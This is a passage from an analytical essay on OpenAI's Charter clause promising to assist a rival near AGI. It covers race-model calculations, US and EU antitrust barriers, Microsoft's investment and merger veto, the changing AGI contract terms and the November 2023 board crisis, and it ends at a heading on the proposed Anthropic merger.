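If the laboratory keeps racing, it can expect 0.7 × (0.4 + 0.6*v*), the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the expected value of the winner. If it yields, it can expect 0.9*v*. Yielding is better when *v* is above about 0.58. Armstrong and colleagues use enmity, *e*, which equals 1 − *v*, so yielding is better when enmity is below about 0.42.

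If a third laboratory keeps racing whatever happens, so that yielding reduces the risk only to 25%, the trailing laboratory should yield only when *v* is above about 0.85. This assumes that it likes both competitors equally. If the third is less scrupulous, the threshold is higher.

These results follow from the general rule that yielding is better when *v* > *p*/(*p* + *g*), where *p* is now the trailing laboratory's chance of winning and *g* is the proportional rise in the chance of avoiding catastrophe if that laboratory yields. In the first case, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 70% to 90%, so *g* is about 0.29.

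| Case | Chance of winning | Risk if it races | Risk if it yields | *v* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories | 40% | 30% | 10% | 0.58 |
| A third keeps racing | 40% | 30% | 25% | 0.85 |
| Two laboratories, one far behind | 10% | 30% | 10% | 0.26 |
| Yielding does not reduce the risk | 40% | 30% | 30% | 1.00 |
| Gan's three equal laboratories | 33% | 75% | 53% | 0.27 |

A laboratory that is far behind gives up little by yielding. A third competitor weakens the case for yielding but doesn't always defeat it. In Gan's scenario, even one of three equal competitors should yield fairly readily, because the race is so dangerous that having one fewer competitor nearly doubles the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

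The promise looks even better if both laboratories make it before either knows who will lead. If each is equally likely to lead, its expected value is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*) under a shared clause and 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*) in a race. The shared clause is better even for a laboratory that places no value on its rival's success (*v* = 0), because its chance of coming first stays the same while the danger falls. OpenAI's Charter binds only OpenAI, so OpenAI offered its rivals this protection without getting any in return.

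### Objections and what drafting could do about them

The promise costs most when it falls due, because by then investors stand to lose a fortune if OpenAI stops competing. For a company that considers only those investors, *v* is close to zero. A defender of the clause can reply that a company should therefore make the promise early, while less money is at stake and nobody knows who will lead.

OpenAI could partly address this through drafting, by signing agreements with named rivals in advance and giving an outside body the right to enforce them. It could also raise *v* by arranging for the laboratory that yields to receive part of the winner's profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the Armstrong model to study a related idea, in which AI companies promise in advance to share extreme profits. But the parties to a contract can renegotiate it, and the pressure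 to do so would be greatest just as it was about to take effect.

A laboratory that does not want to yield can also decide, perhaps sincerely, that its rival is unsafe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap" that arises when laboratories hold different beliefs about safety, and suggests that unequal investment in safety research could be enough to produce it. A company that has spent more on safety than the leader has an honest reason to think it should develop the technology first.

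Sometimes the leading rival will be reckless, and a clause that made a company help it would be worse than no clause. The remedy is to let an outside assessor decide whether the leader is reckless, using tests that the laboratories agreed on before any of them was ahead. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, recommends that laboratories test each other's models and share reports of safety incidents. A few years of this would give an assessor a record to judge, and might also reduce hostility between the laboratories. A well-drafted clause could answer much of this objection, although assessors can be wrong and the tests would need regular updating.

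Yielding also concentrates power, because one laboratory would end up with AGI, its former competitor's help and nobody close behind. OpenAI promised in the same Charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and it now argues for a competitive ecosystem of AI developers. Safety could also suffer. Askell and colleagues note that a company able to keep out all later competitors would probably feel less market pressure to be careful, though still some.

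The usual reply is that a race may also leave one winner, if being first brings a decisive advantage, and that this winner will have hurried more. This is persuasive only if the advantage is decisive. If several laboratories would otherwise reach AGI within a year of each other, yielding removes a check on the leader. An agreement could require the leader to share benefits and accept outside oversight, and could limit help to a loan of computing power instead of a merger, so that the second laboratory survives. Competition law may restrict some of these arrangements. The deeper problem is that nobody may be able to enforce the terms, however they are drafted, against a company that already has AGI.

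Based on Gan's model, laboratories might be able to slow a race without choosing a winner if they all published their capability findings at once. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by a common rule. But real laboratories publish late and selectively, and publishing would also give the findings to foreign rivals.

Critics can also object that the clause rewards whoever raced fastest. If the leader expects to receive its rivals' staff and chips, coming first is worth more, and in Gan's model a bigger prize makes every laboratory race harder. The clause might then calm the last stage of the race but worsen the earlier ones. OpenAI's requirement that the project be safety-conscious partly answers this objection, because a reckless leader would get no help. The requirement would answer it better if the assessor reviewed the leader's conduct over several years and disqualified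 one that had skipped safety tests to get ahead.

There is also a case for asking the leader to wait instead of helping it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms and a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond the threshold, so the follower adds none until it takes the lead. When the firms restrain themselves in this model, the leader pauses and the follower keeps racing until it catches up, which is the reverse of the assist clause. If the danger is low, both firms race, and if they can hide their progress, restraint is harder to sustain. Still, the model shows how assistance could backfire by pushing the leader further beyond what anyone knows how to make safe. OpenAI could guard against this by making its help conditional on the leader pausing for tests, or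 by restricting the help to safety work.

Finally, two laboratories with the same clause may each wait for the other to yield. Suppose each has a 50% chance of winning and values the other's success at 0.8, and the risk is 30% if they race and 10% if one yields, as before. Racing is then worth 0.63 to each, yielding is worth 0.72, and having the other yield is worth 0.9. Each would rather yield than race, but would much rather receive help than give it. Trust makes this worse because, as Askell and colleagues observe of games with this structure, a player who is more confident that the other will yield has less reason to do so itself. Both laboratories could also stand down, and a third could then overtake them.

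The two laboratories could answer this objection almost completely by agreeing in writing, in advance, on who will measure their progress, on what date, and what happens if the result is too close to call. They could then form a joint project or toss a coin, since either would be better for both than continuing to race.

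## Whether antitrust law allows a company to assist a rival

The assist clause would work best if laboratories agreed in writing, before any of them was ahead, on who would yield and when. Such agreements are highly suspect under antitrust law, which rests on the assumption that customers benefit when companies compete. OpenAI could probably stop competing lawfully if it decided alone. Promising a rival that it would stop would carry a serious legal risk, but without such a promise the rival would have no grounds to sue if OpenAI kept competing.

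### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the section as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies thinking of slowing down together.

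A plaintiff must first prove an agreement. An unwritten understanding is enough, even if the companies never act on it. But Felstead, who applies the section to the assist clause, notes that competitors do not break the rule merely by watching and matching one another.

The court then applies one of two tests. Some agreements harm competition so reliably that courts treat them as illegal per se, without examining their actual effects. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output usually fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

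A judge who applied the per se rule to an agreement to stop building AGI would not consider whether the agreement made anyone safer. Even under the rule of reason, a company has little room to argue that competition itself is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' defence of a ban on competitive bidding, which was that price competition would lead to unsafe work. A laboratory would do better to argue that working with a rival produced something customers want, such as a more reliable model.

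A company could also ask the court not to apply the per se rule. Felstead notes that courts have sometimes declined to apply it when they had little experience with a type of arrangement, or when a product could not exist without cooperation. Sports teams, for example, must agree on rules before they can sell matches. An agreement to yield in a race to AGI would be new to a court, but a company that relied on that argument would be taking a large risk.

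An assurance from one agency does not remove the antitrust risk, because the Department of Justice (DOJ), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue. The DOJ can also bring criminal charges, and private plaintiffs can usually claim three times their losses.

### Stopping and assisting

Felstead distinguishes the promise to stop competing from the promise to assist a rival. If OpenAI had promised only to stop competing, a court might regard its decision to stop as unilateral. Section 1 would then not apply, even if the decision reduced output as much as a cartel would. But a rival presumably has to accept OpenAI's help, and the Charter provides for "case-by-case agreements". Once OpenAI signed one, a court might see two competitors agreeing to restrict output.

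The antitrust risk comes from combining the assistance with a promise to stop competing. The assistance alone would not reduce output, since a rival with more chips could probably build more. Holland & Knight contrast an agreement to slow down collectively with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable, and say a court would see the two very differently. An assistance agreement modeled on the second would be much safer, but it would leave out OpenAI's promise to stop competing.

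Felstead also assesses four versions of a pause that the researchers Alaga and Schuett proposed for laboratories whose models turn out to be dangerous.

| Type of pause | What the laboratories do | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little |
| Agreed | They contract to pause if a model fails a danger test | Considerable, possibly illegal per se |
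| Through a shared auditor | Each contracts with the same auditor and pauses when it reports a failure at any of them | Still resembles a joint restriction, but has a better claim to the rule of reason |
| Required by law | They obey | None |

An outside assessor who decided when a laboratory must stop competing and assist a rival would resemble the shared auditor. Objective tests would help the laboratories show that they were not just protecting their profits, although one company's output would still depend on another's progress.

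### Article 101 of the EU treaty

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) devotes more than 25 pages to the assist clause under European Union law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition by object or effect. An agreement restricts competition "by object" if it is so harmful by nature that regulators need not prove its effects.

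The article covers American companies whose conduct affects trade in the EU. It also covers nonprofits that offer goods or services on a market, so having a charitable parent would not exempt OpenAI. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order it to end the conduct. An agreement that breaks the rule is void, so a rival could not enforce it.

OpenAI's Charter falls outside Article 101 as long as OpenAI decided independently to adopt it. The risk grows if other laboratories adopt the same clause. Hua and Belfield warn that regulators could see matching public promises as a way of reaching a common understanding. In a 2016 case about container shipping, the Commission took the preliminary view that companies had broken Article 101 by publicly announcing price rises, even without a direct agreement. A laboratory may adapt intelligently to what its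 rivals do, provided it makes its own decision. But laboratories that agree to adopt the clause together could break the law on the day they agree, even if no project ever triggers it. Yet a shared clause would protect them better than OpenAI's one-sided promise does.

OpenAI could also break the rule when it carried the promise out. It would be acting alone if it slowed its research, moved staff to safety work or disbanded a team, but it could lose that protection by discussing the timing or method with the leader. A joint research project would be an agreement, and the Commission would be most likely to object if:

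- both laboratories could have built the technology independently;
- they began to cooperate when they were close to launching it; and
- the remaining competitors were weak.

The Charter's example of a trigger describes a late stage of development, when OpenAI may well be close to success itself.

If adopting the clause and carrying it out both break the rule, the Commission can treat them as a single continuous infringement. Each participant may then be liable for what the others did, and the fine may be higher. The Commission can also punish conduct that would otherwise be too old, because the five-year time limit starts only when the infringement ends.

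A research agreement can be automatically exempt from the prohibition under a block exemption. If AGI would mainly improve existing products, the partners' combined share of the existing markets must not exceed 25%. If AGI would create a new market, the exemption covers the research and the seven years after the first sale, unless the agreement eliminates effective competition in innovation. In either case, the agreement must not limit output or sales, with some exceptions, so a contract that required OpenAI to stop releasing models would probably not qualify. Hua and Belfield worked from the 2010 rules, which the Commission replaced in 2023, so a company would have to check the conditions again.

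Without the block exemption, the companies must prove four things under Article 101(3): that the agreement improves products or advances technical progress, that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, that the restrictions are indispensable, and that effective competition remains.

A safer AGI could count as an improved product. The Commission's guidelines give the example of two engineering companies that pool their research on a fuel-saving car part. However, the companies would need evidence that their agreement had caused the extra safety. Competition authorities normally assume that a race produces better products, so OpenAI would have to show that racing makes AI more dangerous. Mathematical models of AI races would help, but a regulator could easily dispute their assumptions. Hua and Belfield suggest relying partly on cost savings, which are easier to measure. A regulator could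 also ask why the companies needed to stop competing if audits might have made AI just as safe.

The last condition conflicts with the purpose of the clause. Hua and Belfield call this a catch-22 because an agreement is more likely to be lawful when more competition remains, but it then does less to slow the race. They recommend a middle course in which enough laboratories cooperate to slow the race while others keep competing. But a trailing laboratory has much less reason to stop competing if a strong third competitor will keep racing.

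Their drafting advice is that companies should:

- adopt the clause independently, without urging competitors to do the same;
- carry it out alone where possible, for instance by slowing research or putting staff on leave;
- start any cooperation early and leave viable competitors outside it;
- move the trailing laboratory's research to a related field, such as AI safety, instead of closing it down;
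- combine complementary skills and resources, so that they can point to measurable savings.

A company that followed all this advice would be much safer legally, but its promise would be weaker. The clause takes effect only when a rival is close to AGI, so OpenAI could start early only by signing agreements years ahead. Those agreements create most of the legal risk.

### Three ways of keeping the promise

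Suppose OpenAI's board concludes that a suitable rival is a year from AGI and announces, without warning the rival, that OpenAI is halting the training of frontier models. Both American and EU law would very probably allow this. That could change if the two chief executives had discussed the date beforehand, or if the rival had promised something in return. Starting talks soon afterwards about helping the rival would also be risky, because a plaintiff could argue that the halt was the first part of a deal. OpenAI's best defence would be minutes, written before any contact with the rival, that recorded the board's own reasons for the halt.

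Suppose OpenAI signs a contract to halt for two years and lease the rival a fifth of its computing power. OpenAI has 30% of the market, the rival has 35%, and the other competitors are weak. Leasing computers to a competitor is an ordinary sale, but the promise to halt is probably illegal in both the United States and the EU. An American court might hold it illegal per se. In the EU, the companies' combined share of 65% would be far above the 25% limit if AGI improved existing products. Their late start and weak competitors would count against them either way.

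Several facts could help the contract survive an antitrust challenge. An American court would be more likely to apply the rule of reason if the companies ran a genuine joint safety project and could show that the project required the halt. In the EU, it would help if OpenAI could not have built AGI without a partner, or if three or four strong laboratories were still competing. Removing the promise to halt would help most. OpenAI could lend the machines for safety testing and decide separately whether to halt its own training, although a court might still infer an unwritten agreement if the loan and the halt happened together.

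A payment from the rival to OpenAI would make the contract harder to defend. A share of the rival's profits might persuade OpenAI's investors to accept a halt, but EU law treats paying a competitor to delay a product as a restriction of competition by object. The rival could more safely pay an independent charitable trust. Hua and Belfield see little risk in this, provided the trust does not sell anything on a market.

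In the third version, OpenAI merges with the rival. A merger ends competition more completely than a contract does, but the companies can find out beforehand whether the authorities object. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The companies must notify the DOJ and the FTC of a large deal and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. The agencies can extend the wait with an in-depth investigation, known as a Second Request. They look at how closely the companies compete, which competitors would remain, and how easily a newcomer could enter the market. If they object, they can go to court to block the merger or negotiate conditions.

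State attorneys general can also sue on their own to block a merger, as The National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General* explains. Paramount Skydance's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery shows how many parties merging companies may have to satisfy. According to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026), the DOJ declined to challenge the deal in June, but 12 states sued in July and settled in September. The European Commission also imposed a condition. The deal closed on October 6, a day after a Supreme Court justice denied a request by a group of consumers to halt it. Their lawsuit continues.

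A merger between two leading AI laboratories would probably face at least as much resistance. OpenAI would have to keep making its own competitive decisions until the deal closed, so a year-long review would use up half of the two years in the Charter's example. Approval would be more likely if several strong competitors remained, if OpenAI sold its consumer products to a third company, or if OpenAI was about to fail and no other buyer would harm competition less. The European decision is especially hard to predict because the Commission has just overhauled its merger guidelines for the first time in 20 years, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). But if the authorities allowed the merger, the two laboratories would become one company and could stop competing with each other without breaking Section 1 or Article 101.

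### The position in late 2026

American companies lost their main official guidance on working with competitors in December 2024, when the DOJ and the FTC withdrew guidelines they had issued in 2000. Felstead describes the guidelines' "safety zones", which protected most collaborations with a market share of up to 20% and research projects with at least three independent rivals. He doubts that these zones would have helped leading AI laboratories much.

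The agencies opened an inquiry into replacement guidelines in February 2026 and took comments until May, according to the newsletter AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In its comment, ICLE proposed protecting research collaborations below a 25% market share. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and lets the ventures limit damages to plaintiffs' actual losses. However, the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) proposes amending the Act to allow pauses that respond to specific dangers, under a transparent, time-limited process that outsiders can review.

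The Law Reform Institute has drafted a separate bill, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, modelled on an exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. It would allow companies to exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from frontier models. This would probably cover lending computers for safety tests, but it is less clear whether it would cover a promise to stop training, which is not obviously "assistance".

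In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for laboratories to slow down together and asked the government for a narrow waiver. Six days later, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies broke Section 1 by agreeing to slow down, and that this made the users' subscriptions less valuable. The case is *Buist v. Anthropic*, according to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026). The plaintiffs want damages and an order against joint limits on development speed, computing power or release dates.

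The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Much of their case rests on statements that the companies' leaders made on the day Amodei published his essay, though the plaintiffs also allege earlier talks. Public support for an essay is fairly weak evidence of an agreement. Sam Altman said he agreed on the need to pace development, but he committed OpenAI to letting in independent evaluators, which does not in itself limit output. Private messages that settled dates or limits would be much stronger evidence. The court had not ruled on the allegations when Arab48 reported them on September 21.

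Officials have shown little sign of granting the companies an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the DOJ's antitrust division, suggested that existing law allows coordination on safety and said any laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The DOJ is reportedly considering new guidance. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said a request for regulation together with an antitrust exemption sounded like "moat-digging".

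### The case against an exemption

Ferguson worries that large companies will use safety to keep out competitors. New regulations raise the cost of entering the market, and an exemption would then let existing companies coordinate behind that barrier. Smaller companies have the same fear. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, argued that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

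Hua and Belfield cite a precedent for this concern, a European case in which cooperation between detergent makers on an environmental goal turned into a cartel. A regulator would also find it hard to tell from outside whether a laboratory was delaying a model because it was unsafe or because delay was profitable.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned antitrust experts. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One objected that antitrust agencies lack the authority and expertise to trade competition off against safety, and that accepting safety as a justification could lead to accepting many other goals unrelated to competition. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that developers had shown they would not put safety first on their own.

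Critics also say an exemption is unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the DOJ's antitrust division, argues the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. This argument is convincing for joint testing and sharing information about threats, which the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity already supports. It is much weaker for the assist clause because, according to Mondaq, the statement leaves unclear whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, output or release dates.

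A legal requirement to pause would avoid the antitrust problem and bind companies that had made no promise. It would also leave the decision with a public authority, which answers much of the critics' case. But a general pause would not require OpenAI to help anyone, so OpenAI would still need an agreement with the rival to assist it. OpenAI could ask the DOJ in advance how it would view such an agreement, through a procedure called a business review, but it would need a named partner and actual terms. A favourable reply would not prevent private plaintiffs or the European Commission from objecting.

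## Microsoft's investment and the 2023 board crisis

In 2019 Microsoft became OpenAI's largest investor and gained the power to block any merger, including one meant to keep OpenAI's promise to assist a rival. In November 2023, a day or two after dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive, OpenAI's board discussed merging with Anthropic. The talks failed, and within the week Altman was back and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

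Much of the evidence about these events comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, cautions that the latest batch is a partial record selected to support Musk's claims.

### The capped-profit company

A charity cannot sell shares, so in March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a partnership that could take investors' money but capped their returns. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive any returns above the caps. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately and expected later ones to be lower.

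Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If their share of the returns came to $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $500 million.

According to OpenAI, investors and employees signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their financial stake, and their paperwork began with a notice in "big purple boxes". The company described advancing the Charter's aims as its "primary fiduciary obligation".

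The cap did little to prepare investors to lose money for the mission. Suppose the first-round investor's stake is worth $300 million when a rival comes close to AGI. If OpenAI stops competing, the investor gives up the chance to gain another $700 million before reaching the cap. A cap makes investors indifferent to further growth only when they have almost reached it, and a cap of 100 times the original investment is very high.

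In July 2019, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote to colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and doubted that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from selling cloud computing to OpenAI. The cap did not limit those sales, but they would shrink if OpenAI stopped training large models, so Microsoft had a strong reason to want OpenAI to keep competing.

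Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker in 2026 that Holden Karnofsky, an OpenAI board member and Dario Amodei's brother-in-law, objected that the new structure severely undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it, but the minutes record an abstention. OpenAI told the New Yorker that several employees also remember him abstaining. The blogger thezvi quotes the article at length in *OpenAI #16*.

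### Microsoft's power over mergers

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, with an option to invest a second billion. In return, it received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and exclusive rights to supply the company's cloud computing. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse any licence contrary to its mission.

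Brockman's assurance was about licences, but the deal also gave Microsoft a say in the company's future. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found in the court filings, describes approval rights over "Major Decisions". These included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed approval from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any of them.

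Amodei had tried to protect the assist clause during these negotiations. According to the New Yorker article, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the clause at the top, and Altman accepted it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered the provision that let Microsoft block mergers. He confronted Altman, who denied that it existed. Amodei then read it aloud and made a colleague confirm it to Altman. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled.

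Altman told the New Yorker that he doesn't remember this exchange. Microsoft declined to comment to GeekWire on the court filings. The memo independently supports Amodei's claim that Microsoft could block a merger. It does not show that Altman had promised to protect the clause or that he denied the provision, and those claims still rest on Amodei's account. Tech Brew reports that the New Yorker drew on more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while at OpenAI, so his account does not depend only on later memory. But he left in 2020 to found Anthropic and, as a competitor, now has an interest in how people judge Altman.

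The veto may not have done as much damage as Amodei thought, since it still left OpenAI's board free to halt training or send researchers to the rival's laboratory. But Microsoft also supplied the computers and held a licence to the technology, so OpenAI would probably have needed Microsoft's cooperation to lend a rival computing power, and perhaps to hand over its models. Lending staff was the only larger form of help that OpenAI could clearly offer without asking Microsoft.

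OpenAI might have argued that Microsoft had to approve any merger the Charter called for, because Microsoft, like other investors, had accepted that the Charter came first. Microsoft could have replied that agreeing to bear a loss did not mean giving up its vote, and that the Charter never requires a merger because it doesn't specify what form assistance must take. Microsoft's argument seems stronger, at least as long as OpenAI could help the rival in some other useful way.

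Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft's approval rights still covered OpenAI's 2025 plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, even though Microsoft had no seat on the board. An investment led by Japan's SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing that change by the end of the year, so Microsoft could have blocked the investment by withholding its consent.

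OpenAI meanwhile came to depend on Microsoft for much larger sums. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023. During the 2021 negotiations, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". According to notes by Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, the goal people inside the company cited most often in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's leaders said OpenAI needed to reach this target to justify the next investment. The Charter does not forbid revenue targets, but OpenAI could not easily tell Microsoft it was about to stop competing while it needed Microsoft's next investment.

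### The contract clause on AGI

In return for its rights to OpenAI's technology, Microsoft accepted that it would have no commercial rights to AGI if OpenAI built it. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the restriction from this first public wording to its end. OpenAI alone decided whether it had reached AGI, and according to GeekWire, that decision belonged to its board.

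The restriction suited OpenAI's mission, because it would have left the nonprofit free to decide how to share AGI with the world. But the two companies needed a way to tell when it applied, and it is hard to measure whether a system meets the Charter's definition of AGI. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023. Under that test, OpenAI would be considered to have reached AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

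A system could pass one test and fail the other. Software that was very good at selling advertisements might earn $100 billion without being able to do most jobs. A system that could do most jobs might never earn that much if several competitors sold something similar cheaply. The financial test also meant that Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI could pay its earliest investors in full.

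The companies changed these terms again in 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Who decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI | What it meant for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI | A licence only to technology short of AGI |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI, under a test of about $100 billion in potential profits | The same restriction, but harder to trigger |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an independent expert panel agreed | Rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI, but an earlier end to its share of revenue |
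| April 2026 | No decision needed | A non-exclusive licence through 2032 and a capped share of revenue through 2030 |

Fortune (2025) reported that, before October 2025, Microsoft was worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early in order to escape the partnership. The expert panel made that harder. The new contract also left the panel much less to decide, because Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's models whatever the experts concluded. According to OpenAI (2025), a finding of AGI would have ended the revenue share and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods, though those rights would have expired after 2030 anyway.

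Six months later the companies dropped even these consequences. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. OpenAI also became free to sell all its products through any cloud provider. It had a pressing reason to want this, since Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon's cloud business.

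The AGI clause would not have helped OpenAI carry out the assist clause. It restricted Microsoft only once OpenAI itself had reached AGI, whereas the assist clause applies when a rival is close to reaching it first. In that situation Microsoft would have kept its licence, its share of revenue and its vote on mergers.

Microsoft and OpenAI kept revising the contract because both had money at stake and each had something the other wanted. Microsoft had spent billions of dollars on technology it could have lost access to because the definition of AGI was unclear. It had good reason to ask for better terms, and it could withhold its consent to OpenAI's restructuring until it got them. OpenAI wanted that consent, and later wanted to work with other cloud providers.

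Nobody had as much leverage over the Charter as Microsoft had over its contract with OpenAI. A laboratory that might one day qualify for OpenAI's help has paid nothing for the promise, has nothing to withhold, and may not know that it will be the one to qualify. OpenAI has little to gain from stating the trigger more precisely, because a vague trigger leaves it free to decide. It can also avoid the criticism that openly weakening the promise would attract by leaving the text alone. In April 2026 Willison found the Charter's definition of AGI unchanged since at least March 2019. Over the same period, Microsoft and OpenAI added a financial test and an expert panel to their contract, then made both irrelevant.

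### The removal of Sam Altman

By November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members: Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley was "cautiously optimistic" when she joined in November 2018.

Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He waited until a majority of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" to Altman. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

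At the 2026 trial, the former directors attributed Altman's dismissal to a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. One example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner and McCauley testified that they had no notice of the launch and learned about it from screenshots on Twitter. Altman replied that the board had discussed a chat product for months and that he regarded the launch as a "research preview" of existing technology, though he conceded that he probably hadn't emailed the board about it. When asked, he said he believed he was completely trustworthy.

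Witnesses differ on how carefully the directors prepared. Sutskever told the jury that he had spent months gathering evidence, according to *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). In his deposition, however, he called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Most or all of his screenshots came from Murati, by then chief technology officer, and he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

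Murati's position is also in dispute. She testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and sometimes deceived her, but that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the board for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner testified that Murati had no interest in telling her team how her conversations with the board had contributed to its decision. In a passage quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Toner said Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise "that she was the wind". The two accounts are compatible if Murati thought Altman managed badly but did not expect or want the board to dismiss him.

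The board told Murati of its decision on the evening of Thursday, November 16, and asked her to become interim chief executive. It told Altman at noon on Friday and immediately published a short statement saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company within hours. The board had not consulted Microsoft. Murati called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.

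That weekend Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Microsoft prepared to take in anyone who left OpenAI. By Saturday evening, its lawyers had the papers ready to create a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft estimated absorbing OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares OpenAI had promised them but not yet delivered. On Sunday night, after the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.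 He testified that this was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that their joining a competitor would have been worse.

Altman returned as chief executive on Tuesday, November 21, under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

### The proposed merger with Anthropic

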